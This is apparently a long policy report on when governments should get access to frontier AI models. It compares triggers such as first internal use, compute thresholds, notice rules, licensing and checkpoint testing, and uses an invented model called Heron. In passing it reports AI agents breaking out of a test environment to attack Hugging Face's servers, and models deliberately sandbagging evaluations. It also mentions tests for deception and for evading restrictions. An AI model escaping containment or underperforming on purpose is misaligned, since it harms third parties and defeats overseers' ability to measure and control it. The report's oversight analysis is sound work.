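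Another problem is that the rules assess a system at fixed times, while an internal system keeps changing. Companies have reason to keep their public products stable because customers build on them. A company can retrain an internal model on its own code, link it to other models or copy it into variants that each develop separately. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January, then retrains daily and equips with new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a report under the company's own criteria. A trigger therefore also needs a rule for when a changed model counts as a new one. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would leave that rule to a regulator. Officials would have 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial" modification, according to the Office of Rep.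 Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

Regulators still cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, so even a clear definition would depend on the developer to apply it honestly. It therefore makes sense to judge each candidate definition partly by how a reluctant developer could get around it.

The usual definition of internal deployment covers systems available exclusively within the developing organization. Charnock and colleagues object that a model that writes a company's training code needs oversight whether or not customers can also use it. In a statute, the word "exclusively" would also let a developer escape the definition by sharing the model with one friendly partner.

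### First use for anything except training or testing

The most exact wording so far comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It set duties that a developer would have had to meet before using a covered model "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model, except to comply with the law. The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties, take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Within 30 days after the first such use, a senior officer would have had to send the state's attorney general a signed statement about the possible harms and the testing. Although the bill gave the state a right only to documents and not to examine the model, the same trigger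 could start a duty to give access.

The word "exclusively" makes this wording strict, because a single piece of ordinary work ends the exemption. The exemption also covers only the training and evaluation of the model itself, so a developer that used one model to generate data for another, or to score another's answers, would count as using it under the bill. Anthropic's Model 2 would have counted as in use on the day it first produced training data for a different model, if it was large enough for the bill to cover. For Heron, the invented model, the assessment would be due before May 10 and the statement by June 9, three weeks before the first quarterly summary under California's current law.

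The easiest way around the bill would be to label real work as evaluation. Anthropic's prerelease tests of Claude Fable 5.2 already included real software migrations. A developer could give a snapshot to its whole engineering staff for "testing on realistic tasks" and keep all the code. An attorney general could argue that such testing was neither exclusive nor reasonable, but only in court and long afterward. A stricter rule would count a model as used whenever the company keeps and relies on its output. Developers would probably complain that every bug a model fixes during a test would then have legal consequences.

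The bill was also weak on changed models. A developer that had filed a statement for one model did not have to file another for a derivative, which included a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 x 10^25 operations. Heron's stronger June snapshot could have fallen under that limit and needed no new statement. Developers had to file annual follow-up statements only while a model was in "commercial or public use", and a developer could have argued that in-house work was neither.

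Newsom's reasons for the veto don't settle whether this trigger was a good one. In the passage reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe but wanted rules informed by evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and he did not mention internal use. SB 53, the law that followed, replaced the trigger's exact wording with "extensively", which it does not define. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a process for recommending updates to SB 53's definitions, but that process concerns which models and companies the law covers, so it is unlikely to clarify "extensively".

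### Counting people, permissions or reliance

A legislature could avoid arguments about what the model is being used for by starting the duty when a set number of employees, say 50, can use it. The company's login system would record the date this happened. But the developer could limit access to 49 employees, or let everyone send requests through one automated account. Headcount also doesn't show how much work a model does, since one engineer can run hundreds of agents. The threshold would miss the danger, raised by METR, of a few people secretly controlling a very powerful system, while a large team that only tested the model could trigger the duty.

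A trigger based on access to sensitive systems or permission to run code is closer to the source of the harm. Kwon and Casper suggest triggers based on what a system does, such as reaching sensitive infrastructure, running with reduced safeguards or doing consequential work that the organization relies on. Companies keep dated records of permissions, which an examiner could read. An engineer could get around this trigger by copying the model's code and running it from a personal account, or the new model could pass instructions to an older one that already has the permissions. If the law also counted indirect access, it would cover nearly every model whose output an engineer reads.

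A trigger based on permissions could also take effect much earlier than lawmakers intended. Models run code throughout reinforcement learning on software tasks, so the duty would begin during post-training unless the law counted only permissions on the company's real systems. But that narrower trigger would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which had permission to act only in a test environment and broke out of it.

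Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by the kind of work a model does, namely "privileged tasks" that materially shape a developer's research or infrastructure. Examples are AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining core systems. This definition addresses the worry that unreleased models will speed up or corrupt the development of later ones.

The start of internal use is hard to date because reliance on a model grows gradually. Officials could ask what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, or how long agents work without human direction. Both are among the disclosures the paper recommends. But a developer could have a person sign off on every change and maintain that the model only assists. Even an honest developer may not know at first how much the model contributes, since staff can overestimate this, as some at Anthropic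 did with Mythos Preview.

A trigger limited to AI research would also leave out other powerful uses. Kwon and Casper cite Elon Musk's statement that Grok would read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to match them with users. A company could run an unreleased model on its users' private data for years without using it for AI research.

### A measured capability

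*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test based on risk instead of use. Developers should report on an internal system if it poses a higher risk than anything they have released. It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, as helpful-only versions do, or come from a new training method that makes misaligned behavior harder to rule out. Governments could use the same test to decide when their access begins.

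The guide also has the developer keep a "safety case", a structured argument that using the system is acceptably safe, and update it within 14 days if a change to the model undermines it. Adding one tool normally would not require an update. The developer also reports every three months, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

Of the candidates, this one best handles the problem of continual change, but it relies on the developer to do the measuring. The developer could test late, prompt the model badly or train it to do poorly on the relevant tests. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Because internal models are compared with released ones, each time a developer releases a riskier model, it raises the level of risk that its internal models must exceed to be in scope. A company that has never released a model would have no baseline,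 so every model it built would presumably be in scope.

A capability also can't trigger government access until someone has measured it, and staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. Lawmakers could require testing before first use, but they would still have to define first use.

### Total computing spent running the model

Kwon and Casper mention a more mechanical option, a limit on the total computing a company uses to run a model. They expect it to be harder to game, though it may not track risk directly. It would also cap how much a company could do with a model before the rules applied.

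Suppose, purely for illustration, that the duty starts at 10^23 operations. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, a parameter being one of its weights and an active one being a weight it uses for that token. A model with 10^11 active parameters therefore needs about 2 x 10^11 operations per token. (This rule of thumb leaves out some extra work on long documents.) If the company's staff and agents run 10^10 tokens through the model each day, it performs

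2 x 10^11 x 10^10 = 2 x 10^21 operations a day,

and reaches the threshold in

10^23 / (2 x 10^21) = 50 days.

With ten times the use, it takes 5 days. The table converts other levels of use into numbers of people or agents, assuming that each agent handles 100 tokens a second around the clock.

| Tokens a day | Roughly equivalent to | Days to reach 10^23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 100 employees using a million tokens each | 5,000 |
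| 10^9 | 116 agents | 500 |
| 10^10 | 1,160 agents | 50 |
| 10^11 | 11,600 agents | 5 |

This trigger accounts for the scale of use. A company that assigned its research to 11,600 AI agents would have to give the government access to the model within a week, regardless of what it called the work or how few employees were involved.

The threshold of 10^23 operations works poorly for harm that takes little computing. A hundred employees could use the model for more than 13 years before reaching it. An employee who planned a cyberattack with 10 million tokens would use 0.002% of that amount, and a thief who copied the weights would use none. The threshold would probably also have been reached too late for the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI's prototype had 10^11 active parameters and its 1,200 agents ran at the speed assumed here, they would have needed about 48 days to reach it, but they were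 running commands on Hugging Face's servers three days after they started using their message board.

Developers could also delay the date they cross the threshold. A smaller model with 10^10 active parameters, trained to imitate the large one, could process the same 10^10 tokens a day for 500 days before crossing it. Replacing the model would also delay the date if the count restarted with each version. At 10^10 tokens a day from May 10, Heron would cross the threshold on June 29. But its developer replaces it with a new snapshot on June 20, so a restarted count would not reach the threshold until August 9, the day before a 30-day release review would begin anyway. At that rate of use, a company that changed snapshots every seven weeks would never cross it. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring developers to count all versions of one pretrained model together.

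They would still have to decide whether training and testing count. If these count, reinforcement learning alone could start the duty, because the model processes huge numbers of tokens during training. If they don't, the developer can again label its work as testing, so the mechanical threshold depends on the same distinction as SB 1047.

Two cases from 2026 show how differently the candidates would have worked.

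| Trigger | Mythos Preview, with staff from February 24 | OpenAI's prototype, before the July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Use beyond training and evaluation | Yes, from the first ordinary task | Only if staff had also used it for other work |
| Number of staff with access | Yes, once enough of them had it | Perhaps not, as a few people could run all the agents |
| Permission to run code | Yes | Yes, if permissions in a test environment counted |
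| Reliance for AI research | At some later, debatable date | Depends on what else OpenAI used it for |
| Measured capability | Yes, if the tests came first | Yes, if earlier tests had shown its hacking ability |
| 10^23 operations | April 15, at 10^10 tokens a day | No, on the assumptions above |

SB 1047's wording is the best main trigger of the six. It takes effect on the first day the model does real work, which an ordinary engineer could usually identify. A running total of operations would be a useful backstop, since a developer would have to give the government access after 10^23 operations even if it still called the model experimental. Neither trigger would reliably cover a model that escapes during a test. To cover that case, the law would have to count evaluation as use or require access during training.

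### How other laws separate research from use

Regulators of drugs, chemicals and pesticides also had to decide how far a company may go with a new product before telling anyone. Under US drug law, a company must report before the first trial in people. Kwon and Casper note that companies must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial plans before testing begins and results as it proceeds.

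A drug's first human test is a good trigger because it is a physical event with a date, a doctor and a patient. The company also has a strong reason to record the trial, since it needs the results to get the drug approved. An AI developer, by contrast, benefits from internal use immediately and may never seek permission to sell the model. The analogy is also weak because trial participants know they are taking an experimental drug and agree to the risk, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to any. The drug also stays the same throughout a trial, while the model in internal use may be a different one by the next month.

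The rules for new chemicals, which Stix and colleagues reviewed in detail, are a closer parallel to internal use. A manufacturer generally has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical for commercial purposes. It does not have to give notice if it makes the chemical solely for research and development, in quantities no larger than the research reasonably requires. It must still consider what it knows about the health risks and warn anyone who may come into contact with the substance, including its own employees. The exemption no longer applies if the manufacturer uses any amount for another commercial purpose.

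A chemical manufacturer can ask the EPA for an exemption for test marketing, the stage between research and full production. It must show that the trial poses no unreasonable risk and state the maximum quantity, how many people will receive the chemical and how many may be exposed. It must also explain how the trial differs from both research and full-scale production. An AI law could require a similar declaration before a limited internal trial, stating the number of staff, the permitted tasks and an end date. Staff could then use these written limits to judge whether the trial had turned into ordinary use.

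But copying the research exemption would defeat the purpose. The chemical rules can exempt commercial research and development, which is the work in which an AI developer's unreleased model could do the most damage. Quantity is also harder to apply to AI than to chemicals, because a company with enough chips can turn one saved model into thousands of running copies in an afternoon.

Pesticide law treats testing as a possible source of harm. A manufacturer needs an experimental use permit from the EPA to test an unregistered pesticide before bringing it to market. According to Stix and colleagues, the manufacturer must submit results from any appropriate earlier tests, covering toxicity to the target organism, effects on other plants and animals, and harm to the environment. The EPA can refuse the permit if the safety data are insufficient. This permit rule is the closest match to the incidents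 of 2026, most of which took place during evaluations.

Requiring a permit for each test would not suit AI, however. Anthropic's July search alone covered 141,006 test runs, so officials could at most approve a testing program and its isolation measures. Results from earlier, safer tests are also hard to gather. A pesticide maker can learn a good deal in a laboratory before spraying a field, but the first serious test of a model's hacking ability may already be dangerous. AI tests are also harder to inspect than field trials, because they leave nothing to see outside the data center unless they go wrong.

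US rules on dangerous germs do not distinguish between research and use. A laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it possesses agents such as the Ebola virus for any purpose, and must submit plans for security, safety and incident response. Starting government access when a developer first possesses a model would suit the risk that someone steals its weights. The government can list Ebola because scientists already know what it does, but it cannot list a model that does not exist yet. An AI law would therefore need a proxy for danger, such as the amount of computing used in training.

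### Finding a model that nobody has declared

Each of these definitions relies on the developer to notice that the duty has begun and to tell the government. Several laws and bills let officials demand materials "on request", but Kwon and Casper explain why officials may not use that power. Regulators normally establish that the law covers an activity before they demand information about it. To establish that the law covers an internal model, they would need facts such as its training compute, abilities and uses, which they cannot demand until they have shown that the law applies. Under the Senate bill, a company could break the rules for years with a highly capable internal system, and officials would find out only through a whistleblower or an eventual release.

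For well-known companies, officials could avoid much of this problem by asking each one for a list of all models above a certain size that its staff use. Few companies can train frontier models, and an agency can ask for these lists without knowing about any particular model. If the law required companies to submit the lists and update them within a fixed number of days, leaving out a model would itself be a violation. Officials could still receive incomplete lists, and they couldn't ask developers they had never heard of.

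New York's registration requirement does not go this far, because it identifies companies and not their models. A list of models should be affordable. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting to come at the start, when a company first builds an inventory of its internal models. They considered asking developers how many internal deployments they had and how long each had been running, but gave this lower priority than questions about tasks, autonomy and monitoring. The list and the dates would be more useful than those questions for catching undeclared models. A model can have many variants, which complicates the list. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer report only on the riskiest of several similar models and explain why the argument also applies to the rest. That would keep the list short, but the developer would decide which models count as similar.

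Employees are the most likely source of a tip, since a widely used model is hard to hide from the people using it. But they must recognize the violation and accept the risk to their careers. SB 53 protects only employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an infrastructure engineer who came across an undeclared model might not qualify. SB 1047 would have protected employees generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers involved in managing critical risks. It would also have covered warnings about dangerous models that were too small for the bill's other rules. How well such protections work also depends on the trigger, because an engineer can tell whether the team shipped code from a model before the company filed its notice, but would struggle to tell whether internal use has become "extensive".

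Computing records can establish when use began if someone can inspect them. Developers log which models run on which chips, and an examiner could compare total computing use with the use attributed to models on the company's list, then ask about any difference. Small amounts of use would be easy to miss. If each chip does 2 x 10^14 useful operations a second, the 10^10 tokens a day in the example above need only about 116 chips. That is roughly 0.1% of a fleet of 100,000, which could be mistaken for a rounding error. The mechanical thresholds that Kwon and Casper call verifiable can be verified only by someone with access to the developer's own logs.

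Cloud providers could report from outside the company. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to do so. Operators would have had to keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request. This could have uncovered an unknown developer during a big training run. It would have revealed little about internal use, which needs far less computing. In theory, a cluster just large enough to fall under the bill could perform the 2 x 10^21 operations that the example uses each day in 20 seconds. The rule also would have missed developers that used their own data centers, because it covered only customers.

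As a less demanding measure, lawmakers could require the transparency reports that SB 53 mandates at a model's release to give the date on which staff first used the model for real work. Officials would learn the date too late to act on that model. But the reports would gradually show how long developers keep their models in-house, and a false date could be exposed through former employees or old logs. The reports would not cover models that were never released.

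Penalties deter only to the extent that companies expect to be caught. If a developer thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of discovery, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million amounts to an expected cost of $100,000. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model at the bill's minimum training cost of $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. But the fines would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or theft, or imminently threatened public safety. If failing to declare a model had none of these effects, the attorney general could have sought a court order but not these fines.

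Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later use their written reports against them. This argument is more persuasive for false reports than for missing ones. Kwon and Casper suggest fines scaled to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a bar on external releases until a company shows that its internal use complies. The bar could put pressure on a company even over a model it never meant to sell, as long as it applied to the company's other products.

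## Access that begins with training: notice and compute thresholds

A government could avoid arguing over the date of first internal use by tying a developer's duties to training instead. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so the developer has to plan it and can estimate in advance how many operations it will take. If the estimate exceeds a legal threshold, the developer notifies the government, describes the planned run and explains how it will protect the weights. Officials can receive this notice before there is a model to test, and learn from it that one is coming and roughly when to ask for access. The notice can also cover models that the developer never releases.

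### Estimating the size of a run

For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, the standard estimate is

operations = 6 x parameters x training tokens.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For models that aren't dense, the estimate counts only active parameters.

Suppose a developer plans to train a dense model with 2 x 10^11 parameters on 2 x 10^13 tokens. The run will need

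6 x (2 x 10^11) x (2 x 10^13) = 2.4 x 10^25 operations.

That is 2.4 times the 10^25 threshold but only about a quarter of the 10^26 threshold. The developer would have to train the same model on more than four times as much text to reach the higher threshold.

The company can check the estimate against its hardware. If it has 40,000 chips that each do 2 x 10^14 useful operations a second, the run will take about 35 days and pass 10^25 operations on the 15th day. A duty that began only when the run crossed the threshold would start two weeks into training, whereas one based on the planned total could start before training began.

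Post-training adds to a model's total compute. A developer could spend 9 x 10^24 operations on pretraining and cross 10^25 only after weeks of reinforcement learning, when its engineers might already be using the model. To start access earlier, a law has to count planned post-training too.

At the same chip speed, 10^26 operations would keep about 58,000 chips busy for 100 days, compared with about 116 chips for the heavy internal use in the earlier example. A cloud provider would notice a customer training on that scale, though it might not know whether the customer was training one model or several. But an outsider could not tell a run of 9 x 10^25 operations from one of 1.1 x 10^26 without the developer's records.

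### The US reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Companies that were developing a model above the threshold, or intended to, had to report their current and planned training and the physical and digital security around it. They also had to report who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

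The order therefore gave officials early notice and, later, test results, but no right to test the model themselves. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter on training they planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. The companies' reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were.

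California's SB 53 kept the compute threshold but does not require a company to tell the state that a training run has started. In the text that the California Department of Technology reproduces, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a model and intends to use enough computing to pass the threshold, so its legal status changes on the first day of training.

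### The EU's two-week notice

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The duty can start before training ends because, according to the Act's preamble, developers allocate computing in advance and so can know that the model will pass the threshold.

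The Commission's July 2025 guidelines tell developers to make the estimate before the main pretraining run begins. They allow an error of up to 30%, so a developer could honestly report 9 x 10^24 for a run that turned out to need 1.1 x 10^25. The developer would have to send its notice when it discovered the mistake.

The plan for Heron, the invented model, is settled on January 11. It calls for about 2 x 10^26 operations, so the developer already knows that training will pass 10^25. If the Act covers Heron, notice is due by January 25, a week before pretraining starts and 105 days before engineers first use the model. If the developer ignored its plan and counted from the day training actually passed 10^25, February 5, it would have until February 19.

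The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, but it does not have to describe the model's abilities, which nobody knows yet. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the stricter duties apply while the Commission decides whether to accept this. As the dispute over internal use showed, a developer that never intends to sell the model in Europe may also argue that it does not have to give notice.

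### Notice or a license to train

Giving notice takes a developer little effort, because the information is already in its training plan, and the developer does not have to wait for an answer. Under a licensing system, the developer cannot start training until officials approve its application. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring a license for any training run above a set compute threshold. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic asked for government power to begin at a later point. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, describes the framework as a call for authority to block risky models from deployment, although Amodei's November proposal extended this to risky training.

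Of these measures, only a license can stop a dangerous model from being created. This matters if the main worry is theft of the weights or misbehavior during training, since approval at release would come too late for either. But officials would have to decide before there was a model to test. They could assess the developer's security, monitoring plans and record with earlier models, though the developer's forecast of the new model's abilities might be badly wrong.

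California's SB 1047 offered intermediate options. According to LegiPlex's summary, an early draft would have required developers to determine before training whether they could rule out certain hazardous capabilities, and to report to a new state division. The version that Governor Newsom vetoed dropped that forecast. It would instead have required developers, before training, to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down fully and write a safety protocol. None of these steps requires predicting what the model will be able to do.

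*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), released by the California governor's office on November 18, recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent safety testing and verification through all stages of training, development and deployment. The state would also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Outside testers would get access during training without the state licensing each run. The release does not specify when in training the testing would start, and the recommendations are not yet law.

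### Frontier models below the threshold

A compute threshold is useful only if dangerous models exceed it. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that cast doubt on the most common American threshold, 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that many used considerably fewer and that public estimates had typically been too high. An Anthropic employee later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion thread.

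A rule with a threshold of 10^26 would therefore have produced no notice for most of those models. SB 53 has this gap now. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained one model above the threshold, but the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic could sell a smaller model without a report. It has published system cards for its leading models anyway. A threshold of 10^25 would cover any of these models that reached it, but Kaplan's figures don't show how many did.

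The largest models may still be well above both numbers. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run, which the company has put off until January 2027, will need about 1.5 x 10^27. If so, a threshold of 10^26 would cover that run long before Anthropic had a finished model, but would miss several models on sale at the same time that were trained with less compute.

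Nesov's revisions show how hard it is to check from outside a company whether a model has crossed a compute threshold. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 x 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's article, Nesov cut the estimated hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. Part of the uncertainty came from not knowing the number format. Chips do at least twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so someone who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, could still misjudge the total by a factor of two or more. A regulator who suspected that a developer had failed to give notice would need the developer's training records to find out.

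### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a certain level of ability takes *C* operations today, it will take *C* / 6^*t* after *t* years. It drops below a fixed threshold *T* when

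*t* = ln(*C* / *T*) / ln 6.

For a model like Heron, with *C* = 2 x 10^26 and *T* = 10^26, this gives ln 2 / ln 6 = 0.39 years, or 4.6 months. If Heron's training is as efficient as its competitors' when it begins on February 1, another developer could start training an equally capable model in late June without passing the threshold of 10^26. Heron would not go on sale until September.

The table also gives results for a slower rate of threefold a year, because the sixfold estimate is an average and could be too high for some abilities.

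| Operations needed today | Below 10^26, sixfold gains | Below 10^25, sixfold gains | Below 10^26, threefold gains | Below 10^25, threefold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 x 10^26 (Heron) | 4.6 months | 20 months | 7.6 months | 33 months |
| 3 x 10^26 | 7.4 months | 23 months | 12 months | 37 months |
| 10^27 | 15 months | 31 months | 25 months | 50 months |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 gains 15 or 16 months at the faster rate and only about two years at the slower one, which is still a short time for legislation.

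This calculation holds ability constant, which a government may not want to do. An ability that is alarming in 2027 could be ordinary by 2029, once defenders have equally good tools. If the government wants to examine the most advanced models of the time, a fixed threshold can keep working as long as the leading companies keep making their training runs bigger. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a government worried about a particular danger, such as help with designing a pathogen, needs to catch the tenth company to reach that ability as well as the first, and a fixed threshold is increasingly likely to miss the later ones.

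### Lower and adjustable thresholds

Lawmakers could lower the threshold each year to match the gains in efficiency. A threshold that started at 10^26 and was divided by six each year would be about 1.7 x 10^25 after one year, 2.8 x 10^24 after two and 4.6 x 10^23 after three. About 270 of the chips in the earlier example would cross that last threshold in 100 days. Many startups and some universities could then have to give notice of models far behind the frontier.

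David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has objected to a compute threshold of 10^25. On October 17, 2026, he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. His objection is strong against requiring a license or a long evaluation, but weaker against requiring a short notice, which a startup could probably write in an afternoon.

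A preset schedule would also assume that progress is steady. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then about seven times faster. Progress on broader measures of ability did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about what the change means. Still, legislators who had based a schedule on the earlier trend would now have reason to doubt it.

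Alternatively, a regulator could adjust the threshold as evidence arrives. The European Commission can amend its threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's process is slower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that earlier drafts let the attorney general change the law's definitions directly, but under the final version the Department of Technology recommends changes, which the legislature would have to adopt. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the legislature acted on them that year and the change took effect in January 2028, training a model of the same ability would by then take a sixth of the computing it took when the department made its recommendation.

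*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It advises lawmakers to make it possible to replace the metric a threshold uses, as well as its numerical value.

### Thresholds on spending

A law could instead select developers by their spending. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model, with no compute threshold, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, includes annual AI research spending above $500 million among its tests of company size, along with valuation, staff and training runs above 10^26 operations.

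The largest developers could hardly avoid such a test by training more efficiently. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You found that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At that rate, the company passes Michigan's annual threshold of $100 million in about a day, so it would stay in scope even if every model it trained used fewer than 10^26 operations.

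A test of total spending works better than one based on the cost of a single model. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if it passed a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces a clause that would have raised the bill's dollar amounts each year for inflation. The cost of training a model of a given ability has been falling, so the bill would have covered fewer and fewer models as capable as those it first covered.

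A company's spending can determine whether the law covers it, but the law still needs an event that starts access to each model. It could require notice of every planned training run above, say, 10^24 operations, which is low enough to allow for several years of efficiency gains. Small companies would not have to report, and large ones could report their runs in a routine list. This combination answers most of Sacks's objection and would probably have covered the Claude models that Kaplan described. It would miss a small company that found a much cheaper method or fine-tuned someone else's published weights.

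### Measured ability and designation

Officials could also try to measure ability more directly. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. He wanted the limits to slow development, but a government could use the same measure to trigger access. Developers can measure loss during pretraining and forecast its final value. Loss also reflects better methods as well as more computing.

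Pre-training loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds afterward. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. Developers can also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) observes that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and appear weaker than it was. Companies also measure loss on different data (OpenAI used its own code), so a legal limit would need a common test set.

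Kaplan prefers to test a model's final abilities, its capacity to escape monitoring and the part AI plays in building new systems, and to have independent evaluators work inside the laboratories. This would measure the risk better than a count of computing operations, but most of it requires a trained model. Testing partly trained models could let access begin somewhat earlier.

Finally, a regulator could designate models individually. The European Commission can treat a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a California ballot proposal in which a new state commission would define the capability threshold. Designation can catch an unusually efficient model that a count of operations would miss, but the regulator has to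 know the model exists, and a model has no users to count until its developer gives someone access. For a model kept in-house, designation would therefore work best alongside a notice duty with a low threshold, which would at least give the regulator a list to choose from.

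## Testing unfinished models at checkpoints

Once a developer has given notice of a large training run, officials could ask to test the model before it is finished. Examiners could work on a saved checkpoint while training continues, but they would have to decide which checkpoints to test and how far the results apply to the finished model.

### Making a checkpoint testable

Testers have to train a pretraining checkpoint a little further before it can attempt a task. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the minimum Anthropic set for itself at the time, which was enough fine-tuning for the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Testers also give the model the help a capable attacker would have, such as good prompts and the ability to run code. METR warns that without this work, known as elicitation, tests may significantly understate what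 a model can do.

At each checkpoint, officials could start with cheap automated benchmarks and run slower tests only on models that score above a preset level. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies whose models trail the most advanced ones, follows this order. Its benchmarks include questions about laboratory protocols and exercises in finding software flaws. In one of the slower tests, people without technical training try harmless tasks that require the same skills as making a weapon, some with the model's help and some without.

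Behavioral tests check for cheating, deception or attempts to get around restrictions. They require a model that can already act as an agent, so they are most useful during post-training.

Examiners can compare results from different checkpoints only if they run every test the same way. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how engineers manage reinforcement learning, cites research showing that reasoning scores shift with the format of the prompt, the settings for generating answers and the software. An average score can also hide losses, because a model may get new questions right while failing others it used to answer correctly. Officials would have to settle the procedure before the first test and keep the model's answer to each question.

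### How far apart the tests should be

Suppose officials test a model each time its training compute has grown by a factor of *r*. If the first test comes at *C*₁ operations, the compute after *n* intervals is *C*₁ x *r*^*n*. Setting this equal to the final total, *C*₂, gives

*n* = ln(*C*₂ / *C*₁) / ln(*r*).

For a hundredfold rise, *n* is 4.61 / 1.39 = 3.3 with a test at every fourfold increase, and 4.61 / 0.69 = 6.6 with a test at every doubling. *n* is not a whole number because training ends partway through an interval.

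Each interval multiplies the total computation used by the same factor, so later intervals take many more days. If the chips run at a constant speed, the final *r*-fold increase takes up 1 − 1/*r* of the training time.

| Test at every | Intervals in a tenfold rise | In a hundredfold rise | In a thousandfold rise | Share of the run's days in the final *r*-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 50% |
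| Fourfold increase | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 75% |
| Sixfold increase | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 83% |

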